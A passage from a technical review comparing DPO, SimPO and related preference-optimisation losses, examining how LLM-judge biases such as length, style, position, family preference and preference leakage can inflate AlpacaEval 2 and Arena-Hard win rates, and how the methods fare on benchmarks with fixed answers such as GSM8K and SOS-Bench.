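The inflation occurs only if the researchers chose the winning configuration by its score on the benchmark they reported. Meng and colleagues report each method's best performance, but in describing the tuning, they don't name any separate data for choosing it. For Gemma 2, they write that they relied solely on automated metrics during development. If AlpacaEval 2 was among those metrics, its scores are somewhat too high for all the methods. At least one choice favoured the DPO baseline, because on Llama-3-Base they tuned the sampling temperature with the DPO model and then used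 it for every method.

The range of values tried matters as well as their number. The lowest $\beta$ Meng and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.01. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists this value for DPO in all four of its set-ups, and Meng and colleagues found that smaller values improved LC on Mistral-Base. The best value might therefore lie below their range.

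Learning rate can matter more than the objective. On Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM's labels, the lowest rate that Meng and colleagues tried lowered SimPO's LC by 15 points, leaving it 9.4 points below the tuned DPO model. If only one method in a comparison has a well-chosen learning rate, the results could therefore favour that method.

### Independent comparisons

Later papers that use AlpacaEval 2 often test an addition to DPO and leave open which existing objective is best. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a loss such as DPO's and adds a penalty on the model's internal representations. Two small networks, one for chosen responses and one for rejected ones, learn to tell the trained model's representations from the reference model's, and the trained model learns to make them harder to distinguish. Jiang and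 colleagues report consistent improvements on AlpacaEval 2. If the penalty does help, two models trained with the same preference loss can score differently because of regularisation alone.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), who developed neither DPO nor SimPO, compare the two directly in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*. They object to the common practice of comparing the best version of a new method with a baseline at default settings. They also ask how well a method does when someone can do only a few training runs. Their experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours.

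They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from another such dataset, HH-RLHF. All methods used the same learning rates and numbers of training passes. They tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO (from 0.01 to 0.5), six for length-normalised DPO, and 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers, instead of an LLM judge comparing them in pairs.

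The best configuration of each method gave these results, converted here from changes relative to DPO:

| | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the SFT model, % | 60.7 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| Win rate over the dataset's chosen responses, % | 77.1 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Average answer length, tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

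SimPO scored highest on both win rates, but led DPO by only 2.4 to 3 points. In a direct comparison, SimPO's best model beat DPO's on 51.1% of the prompts and lost on 47.5%. Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that the three methods perform similarly at their peak.

The gap widened for less well-tuned models. Among models at the 75th percentile of each method's configurations, DPO beat SimPO on only 44.3% of the prompts. Many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. Both length-normalised methods did better than DPO on average across configurations, so someone who could try only a few settings would be more likely to get a good model from SimPO.

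This measure of robustness depends on the ranges searched, because a range that includes many poor values lowers a method's average. DPO's range for $\beta$ went up to 0.5, fifty times the value that several other teams settled on. Ahrabian and colleagues extended the ranges until performance levelled off or became very erratic, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The results suggest that part of SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 could come from being easier to tune. Meng and colleagues tried only 12 configurations, so they may have been more likely to miss DPO's best settings than SimPO's. But the evidence comes from one model and one pair of datasets, with answers capped at 256 tokens. SimPO shortened answers by 23% here but lengthened them in three of the four AlpacaEval set-ups, so its effect on length evidently depends on the data.

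The benefit of length normalisation changes with the starting model and the preference data. In the Phi-3 Medium study, it improved DPO's win rate over the SFT model by about 1.3 points. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, it helped DPO on Mistral-Base but not on Mistral-Instruct. On Mistral-Base it brought DPO's length-controlled win rate close to SimPO's, but DPO's raw win rate was still lower, at 17.7% compared with 20.8%.

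## Which judge biases can raise a win rate without a better answer?

An LLM judge is biased if something other than the quality of the answers consistently shifts its verdicts in one direction. Training can make a model's answers longer, more heavily formatted, more pleasing in tone or more like the judge's own writing, and each of these changes can raise the model's win rate without improving its answers. The order in which the judge reads two answers also affects its verdicts, but the model being tested cannot influence that order.

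### Biases that shift scores and biases that change rankings

Suppose that the judge's preference $p_m$ for model $m$ over the comparison model depends on the quality of the model's answers, $q_m$, and on the amount of some irrelevant feature in them, $z_m$:

$$\log \frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = q_m + b\, z_m$$

The constant $b$ is the strength of the bias. The difference in log-odds between two training methods is then

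$$(q_1 - q_2) + b\,(z_1 - z_2)$$

If both methods' answers have equal amounts of the feature the judge favours, the bias raises both scores without changing their order, even if it is strong. It can still change the gap in percentage points, because a difference of 0.2 in log-odds is 3.4 points at a win rate of 20% and 5 points at 50%. If one method's answers have more of the feature, even a mild bias can reverse the order when the answers differ enough in length or style.

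### How often does an irrelevant feature change a verdict?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for 12 biases. They started with pairs of responses that people had ranked. For biases about writing, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each pair so that the worse response had the feature, such as elaborate formatting, and the better one lacked it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the better response was still better. Zhou and colleagues measured how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong. These are the results for five general-purpose models:

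| Correct verdicts that became wrong, % | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Specific detail | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 52.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 25.4 |

The newer models are much less biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but length, formatting and position still affect them. The study did not include GPT-4 Turbo, the original judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

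For strong judges, these percentages overstate how much the biases push verdicts in one direction. Across all 12 biases, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. Many of its changes probably came from instability rather than bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and 118 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

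Training can exploit only biases that depend on the response itself. Besides those in the table, the test covered citations, flattery and emotional tone. It also covered cues that the model being judged normally cannot supply, such as a note to the judge that most people prefer one of the answers.

### Length

Judges favour long answers partly for a good reason, because longer answers often contain more content. The preference becomes a bias when the extra words add nothing. A training method can exploit this bias unintentionally. If the labeller also prefers longer answers, the chosen responses are longer on average than the rejected ones, and the model can learn to write more.

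CPO, whose answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's on Mistral-Instruct, illustrates how this can affect a comparison:

| % | AlpacaEval 2 LC | AlpacaEval 2 WR | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| CPO | 23.8 | 28.8 | 22.6 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2, CPO beats DPO by 3.9 points in raw win rate but loses by 3.0 after length control. SimPO leads CPO by 6 points before length control and 8.3 after it. CPO leads SimPO on Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, but the lead is small enough to be chance. Arena-Hard also uses different prompts, so length may not fully explain the difference between the benchmarks.

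An LC above the raw win rate, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign that SimPO exploits length very little, doesn't set SimPO apart. The starting models and DPO pass this test in every set-up, while SimPO fails it on Mistral-Instruct:

| LC minus WR, points | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| DPO | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
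| SimPO | 0.7 | −2.7 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

SimPO's gap is smaller than DPO's in the three set-ups where SimPO wrote longer answers. Length probably inflates SimPO's raw leads over DPO in those three, but SimPO is still ahead in all four set-ups after the correction for length.

Length matters more for REFA's best model, which was trained for three rounds. Its raw win rate (60.3%) is 9.6 points higher than that of the single-round REFA-Dynamic model, but its length-controlled win rate (52.2%) is only 2.5 points higher. Correcting for length by regression therefore removes about three quarters of the gain. It also reduces REFA's lead over SPPO from 20.4 points to 13.4.

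The length-control regression also removes part of the effect of anything that usually accompanies length, such as additional examples, whether or not it improves the answer. It does not remove biases unrelated to length.

### Style

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined which qualities an LLM judge's overall verdict reflects. They changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge first compared two answers on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. The tested models were mostly fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, along with several GPT models and the very small OPT-125M. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each judge, Feuer and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores:

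| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.04 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give most weight to style and completeness, although the instructions did not rank the criteria. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this because they are calculated across models, so even a high correlation does not show what decides the verdict on a single pair of answers. Including a model as weak as OPT-125M, which does badly on nearly everything, also raises the correlations.

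The criterion scores also come from the judge, in the same reply as the overall verdict, so an answer the judge prefers overall may score highly on every criterion. A factor analysis of 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments supports this possibility. Style, correctness and completeness all load heavily on a single factor, and the loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the style and correctness scores. GPT-4o's style scores may therefore reflect overall quality rather than style specifically.

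The judge's instructions make this more likely. They describe good style as varied vocabulary and a conversational tone, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. Yet Feuer and colleagues call the answers of one highly ranked model verbose, didactic and blandly polite. A judge that followed the instructions strictly should not have given such answers high marks for style.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence because it changes the answers while keeping the model the same. Feuer and colleagues altered all of their highest-scoring model's answers in one way at a time, and GPT-4o mini judged the results.

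| Change to every answer | Loss of score, % |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63 |
| Sarcastic and rude tone | 96 |

The losses are relative, so a score of 40 would fall to about 35 with the factual errors, to 15 with the shortened answers and to below 2 with the sarcastic ones. In one answer, about building a chatbot that reads data files, the error was a single reversed recommendation about formatting the data consistently.

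The changes differ in size. The error affects one statement, while the sarcasm runs through the whole answer and was meant to annoy the reader, so a human rater might well prefer the original too. The shortening instruction asked GPT-4o mini to remove helpful tips and code comments as well as stylistic flourishes, so the shorter answers lost content. The experiment shows that answers containing a serious error can keep most of their score if their style stays the same, but it doesn't establish how much a judge values style relative to correctness.

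A preference-optimisation loss can therefore raise a win rate by changing how a model writes. The labeller can encourage this. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, formatting overturned 46.8% of the correct verdicts of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a version of the reward model that scored REFA's responses. If a labeller marks responses as chosen because of their formatting, DPO, SimPO and REFA will all learn from those labels. This can change how the methods rank only if one of them picks up the formatting more readily, or if they use different labellers, as SimPO and REFA did in the Instruct set-ups.

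The usual remedy, Arena-Hard's style control, corrects only for features a program can count, such as headings and lists, so it would miss a friendly or confident tone. It can also penalise useful formatting, such as numbered steps in instructions. Researchers have shown that even an answer unrelated to the prompt can win on these benchmarks, so correcting for known features cannot make a win rate fully reliable.

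### Position

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used open models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) as judges and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Overall, the judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

Random variation cannot explain a rate above 50%. Suppose that a judge ignores position and chooses answer A with probability $p$ each time. The probability that the two orders give different winners is

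$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

A higher rate means the order itself is affecting the judge's verdicts. These judges were compressed open models, and stronger judges seem less affected. In Zhou and colleagues' test, placing the worse response first overturned 8% to 10% of the correct verdicts of DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Arena-Hard shows the judge both orders. Where the judge simply follows position, the two verdicts cancel and the pair counts as a tie. If this happens on a proportion $r$ of the prompts and the win rate on the rest is $w$, the reported win rate is

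$$(1-r)\,w + 50\,r$$

With $r = 0.5$, win rates of 20% and 30% become 35% and 40%. The gap halves, but the better method stays ahead. Swapping the order thus prevents a systematic advantage, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference on the pairs that become ties.

AlpacaEval shows each pair only once, in random order, so the tested model's answer won't come first exactly half the time. Over 805 prompts, the share in which it comes first has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If the judge followed position on half the prompts, scores would typically be about 0.9 points too high or too low. This would hardly affect a comparison between two methods, because their answers to a given prompt appear in the same position.

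A language model cannot learn to have its answer shown first, so training cannot exploit position bias directly. The bias can still make a labeller's choices less accurate, which weakens the training data for every method that uses those choices.

### Self-preference and model families

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the comparison model, so this bias would lower every tested model's score. It would change how two methods rank only if one of them made its model write more like GPT-4 Turbo.

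A strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgment of each answer's quality from the judge's score for it. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression to compare the judge's scores with those of an independent judge, allowing for one judge being stricter than the other. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether, on questions the judge got wrong, it prefers its own wrong answer more often than a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

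Being told who wrote an answer may affect a judge more than recognising its style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of generated text, which removes writing style as a clue. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Adding labels, true or false, raised scores for selections marked as the judge's own and lowered them for those marked as another's. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard don't label answers by author, so a similar effect there would have to come from the text.

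Awuni and colleagues found a judge bias of this kind between models of the same family. Each judge assessed answers from a model of a different size in its family, but none of its own. The judges made 9,312 comparisons on 194 prompts.

| Win rate of the family's answers, % | Judge from the same family | Average of the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
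| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

The average difference is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. It is important to compare different judges' verdicts on the same family, because comparing one judge's verdicts across families can mislead. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate 16 points higher than the average for the other families, which looks like a very strong bias, but the other judges also rated Qwen highly. The Yi judge gave Yi about the same win rate as the other families, so it would look unbiased, but the other judges rated Yi's answers lower.

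Differences in quality don't seem to explain the judges' preference for text from their own family, since it remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts. Familiarity may explain much of it. The judges assigned text from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other text, so each token was about twice as probable. Controlling for log-probability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this association doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. SimPO uses the same average as its reward, but computes it with the model in training instead of the judge.

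Awuni and colleagues note that 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2. Only the sizes can be compared, because the 6.7 points and the gaps come from different judges and models. A judge's preference for a model family matters most on a leaderboard with models from many developers. Within each of Meng and colleagues' set-ups, DPO and SimPO start from the same model, so a preference for that model's family should affect both about equally.

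### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own answers or labels. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this preference leakage. Unlike self-preference, it can occur when the judge and the tested model come from different developers and are connected only by the training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li, Sun and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate copy of pretrained Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

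To measure the leakage for two of these models, suppose that a model's win rate is $a$ according to the judge that supplied its training data and $b$ according to the other model's supplier. The leakage score is the average, over both models, of

$$\frac{a - \frac{1}{2}(a+b)}{\frac{1}{2}(a+b)} = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

A score of 20% would mean, for example, win rates of 60% from the related judge and 40% from the other one. For the models trained with data from GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores were:

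| Connection between training data and judge | Arena-Hard, % | AlpacaEval 2, % |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 17.8 | 20.7 |
| A closely related model wrote them | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| A more distant model of the same family wrote them | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| The judge only chose between answers, for DPO | 7.7 | 2.7 |

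The effect is not universal. For models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average score was close to zero.

The DPO experiment is the most relevant to preference optimisation on UltraFeedback. Li, Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human-written data, then used DPO with pairs that the future judge had labelled. The average score was 5.2%, far below the 23.6% for models that learned from the judge's own answers. On AlpacaEval 2 the score was 2.7%. For a model with an average win rate of 50%, that would mean the two judges' win rates differed by 2.7 points.

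Leakage seems to occur mainly through style. The judges did about as well as chance at recognising answers from a model trained on their data, but a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three models had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a separate test with GPT and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, and to 9.8% when it removed their formatting.

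InfoNCA's evaluation has this kind of overlap by design. The method trains on GPT-4's scores, and Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks that GPT-4 judges so that the test would match the training reward. This is a reasonable way to test whether a loss raises the quantity it targets, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are better by anyone else's standard.

The DPO baseline also learned from GPT-4's scores, so both methods should share much of the advantage. But InfoNCA uses four responses per prompt instead of two and could learn more of GPT-4's preferences from them. The judges in the direct comparison with DPO were probably people, which would avoid this problem, but that comparison has too few verdicts to be conclusive.

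The labeller and judge are also related in the Base set-ups of the SimPO and REFA experiments, where GPT-4 provides the labels and GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. GPT-4 also wrote some of the answers in UltraFeedback. All methods within a set-up share at least part of this advantage. Comparing models trained with different labellers is riskier, because one labeller's preferences may be closer to the judge's.

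### Using several judges

A panel of judges is the most obvious remedy for one judge's peculiarities. Suppose that judge $j$'s score for an answer is

$$s_j = q + b\,z + e_j$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $b\,z$ is a bias that all the judges share and $e_j$ is the judge's own error. Averaging the scores of $k$ judges with independent errors divides the variance of the error by $k$, but leaves $b\,z$ exactly as it was. If every judge likes long answers, a panel will like them too.

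Agreement between judges cannot rule out a shared bias. Feuer and colleagues found the same correlation between style and the overall verdict for all four of their judges, three of which came from OpenAI. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to one model, but it would appear whether the judges were all judging the answers correctly or had all learned similar preferences from similar data.

A panel does help reduce family preference, as long as no model family supplies too many of the judges. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families. Their panel agreed with the human consensus on only 57.1% of the pairs they checked. Always giving the most common human verdict would have matched that consensus on 42.1%.

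### Training a less biased judge

Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove biases from the judge. They used GPT-4o to write additional rejected responses that contained subtle errors but had an attractive feature, such as a confident tone. They then trained two kinds of judge on this data. The first writes out its reasoning and was trained with reinforcement learning. The second gives each response a numerical score. Its loss, which uses one chosen response and several rejected ones, has the same form as InfoNCA's when $\alpha$ is close to zero.

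| | Correct verdicts that became wrong, % | Accuracy on original pairs, % | Accuracy on altered pairs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge that reasons, ordinary training | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| The same, with the additional data | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen judge that scores, ordinary training | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| The same, with the additional data and new loss | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |

The additional training greatly reduced the measured bias but slightly lowered accuracy on the original pairs. On JudgeBench, a more general test of judges, agreement with the correct labels fell from 53.4% to 49.7% for the judge that reasons and from 60.9% to 58.3% for the one that scores. Results on other general tests were mixed.

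The last column of the table suggests that retraining also gave the judges a new bias, this time against the features. A judge that ignored the features should be about equally accurate on the original and altered pairs, but the retrained judges do better on the altered ones. The features nearly always accompany the worse response, in both the training data and the test, so the judges may have learned to count them against an answer. A judge that marks down good formatting or a confident tone would score higher on this test because of that bias. Checking for it would require pairs in which the better response has the feature.

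### Correcting scores with human labels

Human verdicts on a small random sample of prompts can correct a judge's average. To compare two methods, let $d_i$ be the judge's preference for the first method's answer to prompt $i$ minus its preference for the second's. Let $h_i$ be the same difference according to people. With judge verdicts on all $N$ prompts and human verdicts on $n$ of them, the corrected difference is

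$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h_j - d_j\big)$$

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Its second term estimates the judge's average bias between the two methods without anyone having to list the possible biases first.

The small sample limits the precision of the estimate. If $h_j - d_j$ has a standard deviation of 50 points, 200 human-labelled prompts give the correction a standard error of about 3.5 points. A sample of that size could reveal a bias of 10 points but could not confirm SimPO's lead over DPO, which is 3.8 to 6.4 points in LC. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 1,100 labelled prompts, more than AlpacaEval contains.

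The human sample also has to include answers from both methods. If researchers estimate a correction on one model's answers and apply it to every model, all the scores shift together and any error in the ranking remains.

Li, Sun and colleagues tested a related correction on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model's answer than the other answer. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a held-out set reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Changing the judge's instructions or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it.

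Human labels are imperfect too. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs and excluded one researcher's labels for poor quality. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, or about two thirds. People also tend to prefer longer answers, so correcting a judge to match human verdicts would leave that preference in the score.

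## Do the gains appear when an LLM judge does not decide?

The gains mostly don't appear without an LLM judge. On tests with fixed correct answers, SimPO and DPO score about the same on average, although SimPO is well ahead when an LLM judge compares their answers. Both methods can also make a model much worse at school mathematics. Human voters rated one SimPO model above its starting model, but they didn't compare SimPO with DPO.

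### Six tests with correct answers

Meng and colleagues also ran their models on six tests from a public leaderboard. In the mathematics test GSM8K, the model has to write out its solution. The other five are multiple choice: MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag and Winograd (common sense), and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
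|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K, %:** starting model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| **TruthfulQA, %:** starting model | 40.4 | 66.8 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 53.1 | 66.7 | 53.5 | 59.0 |
| SimPO | 50.7 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| **Average of all six, %:** starting model | 57.3 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 66.9 |
| DPO | 59.2 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
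| SimPO | 59.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 | 65.3 |

SimPO's average differs from DPO's by at most 0.6 points and is lower in three of the four set-ups. In the same set-ups, its length-controlled win rate (LC) on AlpacaEval 2 is 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's.

The six tests also rank the other methods differently from the judge. SimPO has the highest LC in every set-up but never the highest average on these tests. The highest average is KTO's on Mistral-Base, DPO's on Mistral-Instruct, ORPO's on Llama-3-Base and CPO's on Llama-3-Instruct. On Mistral-Base, KTO's average is 4 points above SimPO's, but its LC is 13.1%, compared with SimPO's 21.5%.

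The averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO lowered the GSM8K score by 18 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 9, while the other four scores moved by less than 2 points each. SimPO scores about the same as DPO on GSM8K in two set-ups, but 5 points lower on Mistral-Instruct and 7 points lower on Llama-3-Base. The test has about 1,300 problems, so the standard error of such a difference is less than 2 points, and sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap.

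Meng and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA scores rise because the preference data contain examples that emphasise truthfulness. But UltraFeedback originally included prompts from TruthfulQA, and the Tulu 3 developers used a version without them. If SimPO's training data still contained these prompts, part of the gain could come from training on the test questions.

This also affects the one experiment in which SimPO has a clear lead on the six tests. When the stronger reward model ArmoRM labelled the training data, Llama-3-Instruct averaged 67.7% with SimPO and 66.3% with DPO. Nearly all of that lead comes from TruthfulQA, where SimPO scored 63.9% and DPO 56.3%.

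### Why do mathematics scores fall?

Meng and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the drop in GSM8K scores: the training data, the hyperparameters, mismatched chat templates, and a loss that fails to make good responses more likely.

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's. When Feuer and colleagues changed the template for one Mistral model, its average score on LiveBench, a collection of questions with checkable answers, fell from 14.1 to 3.8. But a template mismatch in the GSM8K test would have hurt the starting model too, so it could explain the GSM8K fall only if preference training made the model more sensitive to the template. Meng and colleagues also found a similar fall with a second testing procedure, which makes this explanation less likely.

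The evidence for the hyperparameters is stronger. Halving SimPO's learning rate on Llama-3-Instruct preserved almost all of the GSM8K score but lowered LC to 44.6%. DPO with ArmoRM's labels reached 48.2%, so SimPO's lead over it in that experiment depended on the higher learning rate, which hurt the model's GSM8K score. DPO's GSM8K score also fell, by 14 points, so a fair comparison would lower its learning rate too.

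The likelihood explanation fits the pattern across methods. In a mathematics pair, changing one token can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so a loss that lowers the probability of both responses may also make correct solutions less likely. Four of the methods include a supervised fine-tuning term that keeps the chosen response probable, and these four kept most of the GSM8K score on Llama-3-Instruct:

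| | Supervised fine-tuning term | GSM8K, % | AlpacaEval 2 LC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 68.7 | 26.0 |
| CPO | yes | 67.4 | 28.9 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 66.6 | 26.9 |
| RRHF | yes | 66.1 | 31.3 |
| ORPO | yes | 64.6 | 28.5 |
| IPO | no | 58.2 | 35.6 |
| KTO | no | 57.0 | 33.1 |
| SimPO | no | 50.7 | 44.7 |
| DPO | no | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | no | 43.9 | 41.1 |

The last two columns put the nine methods in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.85. The four methods that preserved mathematics also raised LC the least. The fine-tuning term may protect the model's mathematics specifically, or these methods may have changed the model less in every respect. The term also does not guarantee that mathematics is preserved. On Mistral-Base, the GSM8K score fell from 28.1% to 4.8% with RRHF, which has the term, and rose to 38.5% with KTO, which lacks it.

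The scores for Gemma-2-9B, which kept its mathematics, help to narrow down the cause:

| | GSM8K, % | MMLU, % | AlpacaEval 2 LC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.4 | 72.7 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 88.5 | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| SimPO (released model) | 88.0 | 72.2 | 72.4 |

Meng and colleagues built the Gemma data the same way as the second Llama-3-Instruct dataset, with prompts from UltraFeedback, responses from the starting model and labels from ArmoRM. The prompts and labeller alone therefore can't explain the fall, and something about the Llama model must contribute. Gemma's win rate also rose substantially without any clear change in mathematics or knowledge. SimPO leads DPO by 4.6 points in LC but has no similar lead in the other two columns.

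### NCA and DPO on reasoning problems

If falling likelihood harms reasoning, a loss that prevents the fall should do better. Chen and colleagues tested this with NCA, the variant of InfoNCA that constrains each response's likelihood separately. They trained two Mistral models on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for complex reasoning tasks. With pairs, InfoNCA's loss is the same as DPO's, so they did not test it separately, and the DPO columns apply to both methods.

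The table lists the six benchmarks, out of eight in the test suite, with the largest differences between NCA and DPO. GSM-Plus, SVAMP and ASDiv contain elementary word problems, MATH has harder problems, and HumanEval and LeetCode test programming.

| % | 7B: start | 7B: DPO | 7B: NCA | 8×7B: start | 8×7B: DPO | 8×7B: NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
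| SVAMP | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| HumanEval | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| LeetCode | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| **Average of all eight** | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

NCA has a higher average than DPO for both models, but for different reasons. NCA raised the larger model's average by only 1.6 points, so most of its 7.8-point lead is there because DPO lowered the average. For the smaller model, NCA's lead comes from a large gain over the starting model, nearly all of it on the three tests of elementary word problems. DPO did better on HumanEval.

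Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on UltraInteract's chosen responses before preference training. They started the smaller one from a general chat model, so it first saw those responses during preference training. NCA makes the chosen responses more likely, so it may have taught the smaller model much of what supervised fine-tuning would have. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the chosen responses first would show how much of NCA's advantage remains.

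Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and programming, where good responses are rare and the model should stay close to them. They think DPO may suit tasks such as summarising and role-playing, where the data contain only relative preferences. The results support the recommendation for NCA better than the one for DPO, because the two methods scored about the same on the LLM-judged benchmarks. The results also don't show how InfoNCA would perform on reasoning problems with several scored responses per prompt.

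### SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues built a much broader test, SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"), from 19 existing benchmarks. It contains about 152,000 questions with known answers and has separate scores for world knowledge, instruction-following and safety. Despite its name, the world knowledge score also covers mathematics, programming and reasoning.

They measured the effect of DPO on three Llama-3-8B models that had learned from different supervised fine-tuning datasets. In each cell, the first score is from before DPO and the second from after it:

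| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

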